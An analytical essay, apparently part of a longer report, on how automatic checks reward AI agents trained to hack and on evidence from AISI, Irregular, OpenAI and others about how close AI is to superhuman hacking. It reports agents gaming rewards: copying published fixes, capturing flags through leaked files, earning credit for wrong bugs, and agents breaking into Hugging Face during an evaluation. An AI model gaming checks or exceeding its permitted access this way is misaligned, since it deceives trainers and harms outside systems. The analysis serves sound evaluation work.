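The check that compares two versions of a program makes two kinds of error. Ding and Wu (2026) measured them in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* by running GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks. The model's inputs passed on 1,286 tasks (85.3%). Ding and Wu then looked for the cause of each crash, using the crash reports where these matched the original bug and mostly having an AI model examine the code where they didn't. They concluded that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different bug and that 10 others left too little evidence to decide. Excluding these 99 lowers the score to 78.8%.

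One of the 89 was for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on a screen. The agent's input crashed code unrelated to the bug in the task, but it passed because the patched version happened to fix that code too.

Incomplete patches cause the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects a correct answer. In a library that decodes camera images, a patch added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. GLM-5.3 triggered the right bug, but the verifier rejected its input because it also crashed the patched version, apparently through the green pixels. Ding and Wu found incomplete patches in 178 tasks, although other inputs for the same tasks could still pass. In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch both concerned a different bug from the one in the crash report.

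Only about 7% of the accepted inputs hit the wrong bug, but that share is low because GLM-5.3 usually found the right one. Of the 213 inputs that triggered a wrong bug, the verifier accepted 89, or 42%. A weaker model early in its training would produce many more such inputs, so a much larger share of its rewards could be mistaken. But an input that crashes the program through the wrong bug still exposes a real flaw, so rewarding it reinforces some skill at finding bugs, if not at finding a particular one.

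Xiaomi considered these errors serious enough to reject the two-version check as a reward. It also rejected AI judges, which gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. Its own verifier compares the agent's crash with the original report and accepts it if the type of error and the innermost function of the project's code match. This check takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same input.

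However, a single bug can crash a program in several places, so exact matching can reject correct answers. Of the 1,187 passing inputs that Ding and Wu judged correct, only 782 produced a complete report that matched the original in type and in its first three functions. A verifier that required such a match would have rejected the other third. Xiaomi's rule is looser because it compares only one function, and the task description includes the function and error to aim for. But including them makes the exercise easier because, as Brumley points out, naming the vulnerable function removes much of the work of finding the bug.

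Checking the causes more carefully takes expert labor. Ding and Wu had an AI model assess every task twice, and at least two experts examined each of the 107 tasks where its two assessments differed. Reviewers then rechecked a sample of 90 other tasks and overturned two labels. Of the agent's 1,435 inputs that crashed the original program, 638 needed a review of the code, and those verdicts still need independent confirmation. This much work is feasible once for a benchmark, but a training run would need it for thousands of attempts and would rely on the same kind of inconsistent judge that Xiaomi had rejected.

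### When a model repeats the easiest bug

Trainers could reward any crash without determining its cause. Brumley objects that real programs usually contain several bugs, so a model can keep earning the reward by finding the easiest one. Once every attempt in a group finds that bug, the model learns as little from the group as if every attempt had failed, so training gives it no incentive to find harder bugs.

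Careful preparation doesn't keep unintended bugs out of hacking contests. Brumley, whose team won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, says that contest cost $60 million to design and that half of its handmade programs contained unplanned vulnerabilities. In the 2025 final of DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 18 unintended vulnerabilities.

His remedy is to have the agent audit the whole program. The agent can submit any number of inputs, and the verifier groups those that trigger the same bug. The score depends on recall, which is the share of the program's known bugs that the agent found, and on precision, which falls when inputs trigger nothing. If a program has four known bugs, twenty inputs that all trigger the same one give a recall of 25%. If the agent finds a fifth bug, the trainers add it to the list. They don't tell the agent how many bugs to expect, so it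 can also report none.

An audit again requires deciding whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's system groups crashes by the sequence of functions that led to them, but Ding and Wu found cases in which one bug produced different sequences. A model could therefore learn to reach one bug by several routes and get credit for each, and training tends to amplify this kind of error. Brumley says security expertise remains the constraint, because people have to build the verifiers, read transcripts for signs of cheating and decide what to do about unexpected bugs.

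### When a model gets the flag another way

A flag proves that the agent obtained a string, but not how. *Ten thousand cyber labs for training and eval*, which describes the TarantuBench benchmark, warns that a leaked file or a broken environment can look the same as a successful attack. The benchmark's second version has 10,000 generated web applications in about 2,400 configurations, with two safeguards. An application releases its flag only after the agent has reached certain steps of the intended exploit, and a separate program compares the agent's requests with the expected route. According to the paper, neither safeguard proves that the agent used the intended technique. The paper also doesn't test whether training on these applications helps on other benchmarks, because doing so was too expensive.

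*CyberBinGym* (2026), which gives agents compiled programs without their source code, uses separate checks for triggering a bug and exploiting it. To pass the exploitation check, an agent must retrieve a flag from the victim's system, and its recorded actions must pass an audit.

Xiaomi's clearest examples of cheating come from software repair, where agents downloaded a newer release of a program and copied the published fix. Before training began, the company had a separate "hack agent" search the training environments for such shortcuts, closed the ones it found and ran it again. New weaknesses kept turning up, so the company repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though this figure includes only what the graders detected.

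In security training, an agent that breaks into the system holding the answers has cheated, but it has also hacked something. The TarantuBench creator had in mind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. If a verifier rewarded such a break-in, training would strengthen a real hacking skill, though not one the trainers had chosen. An agent that instead finds the flag in a forgotten log file has learned little about hacking.

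### Finding, exploiting and whole attacks

In bug finding, the second premise holds best for bugs that make a program misuse memory, because a sanitizer can detect them and OSS-Fuzz has many examples. A website that shows one customer another customer's records may never crash, so trainers have to plant a flag or write a special test. They also have no simple way to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a target has no weakness. Every machine that Normann and colleagues used could be broken into, so their experiment didn't measure false alarms or whether the agent stopped at the right time.

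Exploiting a bug is easier to check than reproducing one. For example, the verifier can test whether the agent made the target launch an outside program, regardless of which bug it used. But exploitation is harder to practice because first successes are rarer. Xiaomi's smaller MiMo model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 95.1% on a corrected version of CyberGym after training on bug reproduction, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym, which requires working exploits. At a 6% success rate, about 37% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no successes and provide no training signal.

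Brumley's ExploitBench offers a way around this by dividing exploitation into 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw, through reading and writing protected memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. In training, a model could earn partial credit for each capability it demonstrates, which the other checks don't allow. But the capabilities are specific to Chrome's JavaScript engine, and an expert had to confirm by hand that each of the benchmark's 41 vulnerabilities was exploitable. Other targets would need similar work.

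To check a whole attack, a trainer could place a secret on every machine in a cyber range and confirm each new access as the agent moves through the network. This would extend the root check from one machine to many and give partial credit. None of the training runs described here covered a whole attack. The Linux agents started with an account on the machine and stopped once they controlled it, and the agents trained on known bugs stopped at a crash.

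## What superhuman hacking would mean, and how close AI has come

Testers have gone further than these trainers and run the largest American models against whole simulated networks and against software that people use every day. Whether the results count as superhuman depends on what the word means, and it has at least four senses:

- Better at one task: the AI beats the best human expert at a particular job, such as writing an exploit for a web browser.
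- Faster or cheaper: the AI is only about as good as an expert, but it does the work in far less time or for far less money.
- Broader: the AI is competent in more specialties than any one person. Somebody who is excellent at breaking into websites may know little about phones or cryptography.
- Better at a whole operation: the AI beats the best human team at an entire attack, from finding a way in to reaching the goal, while the target's staff try to stop it.

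If the argument is right, AI will become better at hacking than the best human experts, either at individual tasks or at whole operations. An AI could do a lot of harm without being that good, as the thousands of copies of Agent-2 could in *AI 2027*.

### An AI system at the top of a bug-bounty leaderboard

In a bug-bounty program, a company invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in its systems and usually pays for the ones it confirms. HackerOne, a platform that hosts these programs, ranks hackers by reputation points. In 2025 an AI system called XBOW, built by a startup of the same name, took first place in the American ranking. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), the startup's own announcement, reports that the system then ranked first in the world for the second quarter and calls this proof that an AI can perform "at the highest level of security research".

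XBOW's figures support a smaller claim. Its post *The Road to Top 1* counts nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the reported flaws and acknowledged another 303, so they had accepted about 41% of the reports as new and valid. Another 158 reports were awaiting a decision, 208 duplicated earlier reports, 209 were "informative", meaning that the recipient took note but saw nothing to fix, and 36 did not apply. The same post says that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which contradicts these numbers.

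The ranking also rewards quantity. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that some people earn a living from many small bugs and others from a few critical ones, and that XBOW resembled the first group. The article gives XBOW a score of around 17, apparently on an impact scale that runs to 50. Prins said such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. Still, in one 90-day period, program owners rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical and 242 high, together about a third of the total.

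XBOW's staff also helped its AI. They partly curated the list of targets by hand, and the company's security team reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules for automated tools required. XBOW also had a company's computers and engineers, while most of its rivals were individuals. *Hacking in the Age of AI*, published by HackerOne, explains that the platform later began to list individual researchers separately from "AI-powered collectives".

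XBOW was therefore superhuman in speed, at least for common flaws in web applications. Its first place doesn't show that it was better than the best person at finding any particular kind of flaw, and Prins, in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, credits it only with being effective at "certain types of vulnerabilities". A year earlier, the company's founder, de Moor (2024), had made a claim about skill in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*. De Moor hired security-testing firms to write 104 new exercises, each with a flag to capture, and compared XBOW with professional testers on them. Even if we accept the result, matching one top tester on web exercises doesn't show that XBOW was better than the best testers.

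XBOW's success is better evidence for the second premise, that a computer can check hacking attempts. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, attributed the success to checking findings with ordinary programs instead of language models, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. The company's post says that XBOW sometimes uses a language model for this as well. To confirm one common type of website flaw, for instance, XBOW opens the page in a browser and tests whether the planted code ran. The check works on live websites as well as on exercises, so XBOW could discard most of its mistakes before anybody saw them.

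### How AISI estimates time horizons

Leaderboard positions are hard to compare from one year to the next. Time horizons are meant to solve this by describing an AI's skill in hours of human work. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains how it estimates time horizons.

AISI tests models on self-contained exercises in which they have to find and exploit weaknesses. Each exercise has a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the exercises and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs each model on the exercises and calculates how often it succeeds at different lengths. A model's 80% time horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, measured in the expert's time rather than the model's.

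To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it estimated d at 4.7 months, which means a factor of 5.9. Because the curve is based on only a few models, AISI repeated the February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the results stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The February estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from programming measurements made by METR, a research non-profit.

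Two models then did too well on AISI's exercises for testers to measure their 80% horizons. The longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. To estimate an 80% horizon, testers need exercises that a model fails about a fifth of the time. Without such exercises, they can't tell whether a model's horizon is 15 hours or 150.

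This came sooner than the 4.7-month trend implied. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, which would take just over two years at that pace. Mythos Preview solved the longest exercises well under a year after Sonnet 4.5 was released. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, so the comparison could exaggerate the jump, but AISI also found that both new models were well above its trend. It could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

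AISI can still calculate horizons for such models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. The limit keeps old and new results comparable. But the best models' horizons now depend partly on how efficiently they use tokens, and understate what those models could do with a higher limit.

A more basic limit is that time horizons can't show AI doing anything experts can't. AISI measures every exercise by how long an expert would take to finish it, so even a perfect score shows only that the AI can do what experts can do. Longer exercises could show AI matching people on longer tasks, but only a contest against people on the same targets would show that it had passed them.

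### From single exercises to simulated networks

Cybench, the set of competition problems behind the forecasts in *AI 2027*, has the same limit because its difficulty ratings are based on how long human teams took to solve the problems. Jones (2025) objects in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that Cybench and similar tests lack the depth and complexity of real systems. Such tests also quickly become less useful as models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

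AISI built its cyber ranges because a real attack joins dozens of such tasks together. The first range, The Last Ones, is the 20-hour, 32-step attack mentioned earlier. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

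AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A few more weeks of work on an existing model were enough for it to complete Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

Both networks were easy targets. They were small and undefended, the agent began with access to the network, and AISI had left a weak route for it to find. The agent also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI expected test networks without defenses to stop being useful for comparing the best models.

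### Zero Energy

AISI responded with Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the range, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

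*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for the corporate offices, systems management and research. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and each runs software that looks for signs of an attack. The agent starts on a machine connected to the network, without any login. AISI gives it only a goal, which is to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part. The agent proves it has done this by producing the hash, or scrambled form, of one administrator's password. However complicated the attack, AISI can again check the result by comparing two strings.

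AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 of its runs. It was much more reliable than Mythos Preview had been on The Last Ones, although all 12 runs were on the same network and the results might have been different on another.

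How the Astra models got in seems to have surprised AISI more than how often they succeeded. The models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about how its services worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, which models could finish by applying known techniques along a route someone had laid out.

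The test had many limitations, most of which AISI stated itself. This table combines the limitations given in Zorz's article and in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public version |
| A router fault gave access to internal systems | Easier |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Easier |
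| A Windows feature that helps protect login secrets was off, for technical reasons | Easier |
| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward | Easier |
| The goal was a single password hash | Easier than keeping access or doing damage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The agents had no internet access | Harder |
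| Better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance might have helped | Understates what the models can do |

The router fault matters most. AISI meant the agents to break into the outward-facing machines first and then work inward, but the fault let them reach protected internal services from the start. They still had no login, so most of the work remained, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore shows that the models can take over a well-secured network from inside, but not that they can get into one. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

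Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building the test, and that human attackers might have needed far less time to pass it. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

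The result is still a large advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models, without human help, found attack paths that AISI had not placed in the range. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

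### Real software and recent flaws

Zero Energy's designers built a network for the test, but the security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware as customers would buy them. Irregular gives the model an objective and plants no flaws. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 such challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
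|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor but still failed most of them. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide. Still, inaccurate predictions seem unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges. An AI that was better than the best experts at everything in the benchmark ought to have solved some of them, unless people can't solve them either. Irregular reports no human scores, so we can't rule that out.

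Some of the challenges that Astra did solve involved zero-days in important products. In a widely used database system, the model found a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. It also took over part of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks. In normal use, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

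Irregular also tested Astra on longer attacks using CyScenarioBench, which has ten scenarios in which an agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures over many stages. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Its scores for avoiding detection were almost the same as Sol's. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

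OpenAI reported more than that. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests against a browser and an operating system that the company calls hardened. A user only had to open a web page for Astra to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. Neither company explains what it means by "hardened", and they probably used different targets. The experts leading OpenAI's tests may also have steered the model toward parts of the software likely to contain flaws. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its product is powerful, but this finding also led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

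Based on this evidence, OpenAI placed Astra above the "Critical" capability threshold in its safety policy. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, especially on the second criterion. Skilled human teams do both of these things, so the rating doesn't imply superhuman ability.

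Brumley's ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, shows how much the choice of flaws can change a score. Shortly before Astra, the best models had reached the last stage of an exploit, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never reached that stage but scored 32% through partial credit, while Astra scored 100%.

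OpenAI worried about contamination, where a model has already seen the solutions in its training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the same engine that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Xiaomi's smaller model had scored 6.0%. noze reads the gap between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much the age of the flaws matters. That seems right but incomplete. The gap may exist because Astra remembered published exploits for the older flaws, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, for instance if the browser's makers had strengthened it in the meantime.

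Memory can't explain everything, because during the test on recent flaws Astra found two zero-days in the engine and used them in an exploit, and there was no published exploit for it to remember. But neither score helps much in judging whether Astra is better than the best person at this task, because nobody knows whether an expert given the same 20 flaws and a fixed budget would score above or below 39%.

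### Direct comparisons with people

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of AI agents with professionals on a real network. Ten professional testers and several AI agents worked on a large university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, directs a group of agents and checks their findings before submitting them. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, 82% of what it submitted, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Jones adds that such agents cost a fraction of what a person does.

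One professional still beat ARTEMIS, and the ten testers were a small sample that may not have included any of the world's best. But the study is a year old, and the models of 2025 could not have solved Zero Energy. A system built like ARTEMIS on a current model would very likely do better. The system's design also mattered, since existing agent programs, such as OpenAI's Codex, did worse than ARTEMIS on the same network.

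The think tank RAND compared AI with less skilled people. In an earlier RAND experiment, participants had eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. Some were novices, while others had technical training and even some background in security. They almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag tasks, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, later solved each of the same tasks in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

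At least one of these runs had an unfair advantage because an agent used what a different model had left behind on the target, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. A beginner with an agent can now do what a technically trained person with a chatbot could not do a year earlier. This comparison covers only the low end of human skill, so it does not show how either pairing compares with an expert.

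These comparisons are good evidence that AI is superhuman in speed or cost on tasks of limited size. It matches professionals on exercises that take them up to 12 hours, often for a few dollars. Claude Opus 4.7 also got a perfect score on Normann and colleagues' Linux machines, where a professional with only a few minutes for each had done worse. On a whole network, the time advantage is less clear, since 15 hours might be longer than a good team would need for Zero Energy. The cost advantage is still large. At $100 an hour, one tester would have to finish in under two hours to be cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

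AI is probably superhuman in breadth as well, though nobody has measured this directly. Within a few months, testers saw the Astra models find or exploit flaws in databases, browsers, phones and operating systems and work out new attacks on a Windows network. Few people, if any, are good at all of these. A proper test would compare the model's results with those of specialists attempting tasks outside their own field. The model would also have to be competent at avoiding detection, where its scores are mediocre.

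The evidence that AI beats the best human expert at even a single task is limited. AI may well do so already in some narrow specialty, since Astra finds flaws in products that many skilled people have searched. But people may have missed those flaws because they were looking elsewhere or had too little time. A human came first in the one contest on a live network, and no published test has yet compared Astra with leading exploit writers on the same targets.

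No one has shown that AI is better than the best human team at a whole operation, and human teams have set a high standard. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) describes two operations by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose red teams attack organizations to test their security. The targets were real critical infrastructure operators with their own security staff. The teams gained control of the whole Windows domain at both, although staff at one had detected and contained the first intrusion.

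The red teams gained roughly the same kind of control that Astra gained over Zero Energy's research systems, but they did it against organizations that could fight back. A fair contest would put an AI and an expert team against the same defended network, with the same starting point and budget. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. If it also invites human teams to attack them, it could compare their performance with that of AI.

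## What automatic checks leave out of a real attack

To capture a flag, an agent only has to obtain a specific string once. A real attacker usually also has to avoid detection, keep access long enough to use it, choose something worth taking, and succeed on a network they were never allowed to practice on. Premise 3, that skill transfers from automatically checked exercises to real targets, depends on how much these extra demands matter.

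Being noticed can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of alerting staff who then shut the attacker out, an agent that made no technical mistakes would finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32). An agent trained only to capture the flag gets no reward for lowering that 5%.

Checking whether an attacker keeps access is easy but slow. In early 2023, a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into a federal agency without warning, imitating a foreign government's hackers. CISA runs such exercises to measure how long intruders could stay on a network. Nobody at the agency noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Under Wei's law, a check should take seconds, and a trainer can't wait five months to score one attempt. A simulation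 could shorten the wait, but the score would then depend on how well the simulation imitated the agency's staff.

Deciding which targets are valuable takes judgment, as it did for the hackers who needed an aviation expert to pick out the C-17 files. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which models judged importance poorly. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. When they reviewed the source code, they labeled many problems "high" or "critical" that an experienced engineer found less serious or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises that AISI had made on purpose. Experts spent so much time sorting the reports that the method with the easiest setup ended up taking the most work. The models were judging flaws rather than choosing files to steal, but a string comparison can't check either kind of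 judgment.

### Software that an attacker can copy

Being unable to practice on the real target matters less for software products than for networks. Anyone can install a common browser at home and attack it a thousand times without alerting a victim, so only the finished exploit has to work on the first try.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly direct test of whether an exploit developed in a test setup can be adapted to work on released software. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts supervising the test found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. The experts were allowed to supervise for safety and check the results, but not to offer ideas or influence the direction of the research, so they probably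 did not steer the model toward promising code.

The same document reports 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its models. All but one involved a zero-day, so the model couldn't have read about those vulnerabilities. Astra solved 10 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1.

Models do sometimes appear skilled when they are relying on memory. In one ExploitBench task that OpenAI describes, Astra received a description of a known flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that one to gain control.

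These skills also transfer to at least some systems that nobody sells. On AISI's research platform, a model with an ordinary researcher's access found a way to reach other users' data in five successive steps. Finding it cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Networks the agent has never seen

Researchers have mostly used older reinforcement learning agents to study whether skills learned on one computer network transfer to another. These agents are small neural networks that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "scan this machine", and train in simulators that reduce a computer network to a table of properties.

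Such simulators are fast because they leave so much out. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) presents one that runs up to 80 times as fast as the most widely used alternative, fast enough to train for a billion steps on networks of 40 machines. It deliberately omits detection, defenders' responses, the need to maintain access and data theft. Its developers built it to study how agents find a path through a network, and they call generalization to new networks the central obstacle to using such agents.

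The slower option is to run real operating systems on virtual machines. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) explains that training on virtual machines would have taken too long, so its defensive agents trained in a simulator and used the virtual network only for testing. Most comparable studies both train and test their agents in simulators.

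Agents moved to a new environment often lose much of their skill. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacking agent that won 99.1% of the time in the simulator it was trained in. When they moved it to a fairly similar simulator, using a program to translate observations and actions between the two, it won 47.4% of the time. Random actions won 0.2% of the time, so the agent kept a good deal of its skill.

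Saika and colleagues also trained a component to make data from the two simulators look alike. They report that it cut the gap between the agent's scores in the two simulators by 70%. But the gap shrank because the agent's score fell to 60.5% in the simulator it was trained in, while its score in the other was no better than before (45.2%). The component was more useful in a third, less similar simulator, where it raised the success rate from zero to 100% (20 out of 20 attempts).

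Security agents are often trained in unrealistic environments. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 studies that apply reinforcement learning to security and looked for 11 kinds of methodological mistake. The average study had 5.8 of them, and 41% of the studies used environments that were at least partly oversimplified. To show the effect, the reviewers retrained an agent that attacks databases through websites. After training only on sites that didn't filter what users typed, it found 88.7% of the flaws in similar sites but 29.8% of those in sites with filters. Training on both kinds of site raised the share it found in filtered sites only to 41.1%.

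Language models should suffer less from this problem. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulated and real networks into two parts. The first comes from simulating the network, including the behavior of its users and attackers, and the second from modeling the agent's task. A language model avoids much of the second part because it types the same commands on a practice machine as on a real one. ARTEMIS, which outperformed nine of ten professionals on a university's live network, did not need its actions translated into real commands. The first part remains, since most cyber ranges run real software but have no employees at work and nobody watching for intruders.

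### Exploitation improved and evasion did not

If training mainly improves skills that a flag can measure, a newer model should gain more at exploitation than at evasion (avoiding detection by security software or staff). Irregular's set of 22 short tasks, separate from its larger benchmarks, allows a comparison.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
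| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The pattern fits the argument well, especially since evasion had the most room to improve. But 22 tasks in three categories and two models from one company are very little evidence. Astra solved 20 of the tasks at least once, and since it averaged 100% in the other two categories, the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If each task counts equally, an average of 52% that includes two zeros implies at least five evasion tasks. With exactly five, Astra would have succeeded about 87% of the time on the other three, and two very hard tasks would account for most of the shortfall.

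There are other possible explanations: evasion may be harder, or OpenAI may have trained its models less on a skill that has fewer uses for defenders than finding bugs does. Irregular also quantified evasion, so it must be possible to check whether it succeeds.

### The same attack on two organizations

How much evasion matters depends on the defender. The two operations that CISA made public in August 2026 are unusually informative about this because the red teams attacked a government services provider (Organization A) and a water utility (Organization B) at the same time and, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), with nearly identical methods.

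At Organization B, security staff took between two and twenty minutes to cut the compromised workstations off from the network, which was too fast for the red team to set up communication with them. Breached.company reports that CISA had to abandon this way in and restart from a foothold granted by the exercise. Staff also detected and blocked parts of the later attack. At Organization A, the attackers' code reached four workstations and nobody stopped it. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organization learned of the breach only when CISA disclosed it. Its security center had received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The failure therefore seems to have been more in the response than in the equipment.

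CISA eventually took over both networks, so a verifier that checked only for control would have given the two attacks the same score, even though one would have failed at the first stage without help.

An AI agent with no skill at evasion might have succeeded against Organization A, but against Organization B it would probably have needed either that skill or a different way in. Two organizations are too few to show how common each kind of defender is. Still, they differ enough that a single success rate against "real networks" would mean little.

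### How noisy AI-run attacks are

Most of the defenders quoted in TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) find AI agents easy to spot. Staff who protect the network at Black Hat, a security conference that many hackers attend, say agents scan everything, try one thing after another and run into decoys left for intruders. Neil Wyler, who helps run that network, said the network's best defense for now is that the agents "trip every wire".

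This evidence is biased because defenders can describe only the attacks they noticed. The same article includes a counterexample from Michael Freeman, who leads threat research at the software company ServiceNow. He said his team had observed a Chinese group whose AI agents were quiet enough to avoid setting off ordinary defenses. Freeman called the typical agent "a bull in a china shop" and conceded that security vendors have an interest in exaggerating the threat. If he is right about the Chinese group, its agents were quiet because of software that people had built around them. A model's low score for evasion would then offer limited protection, since a skilled user can supply what the model lacks.

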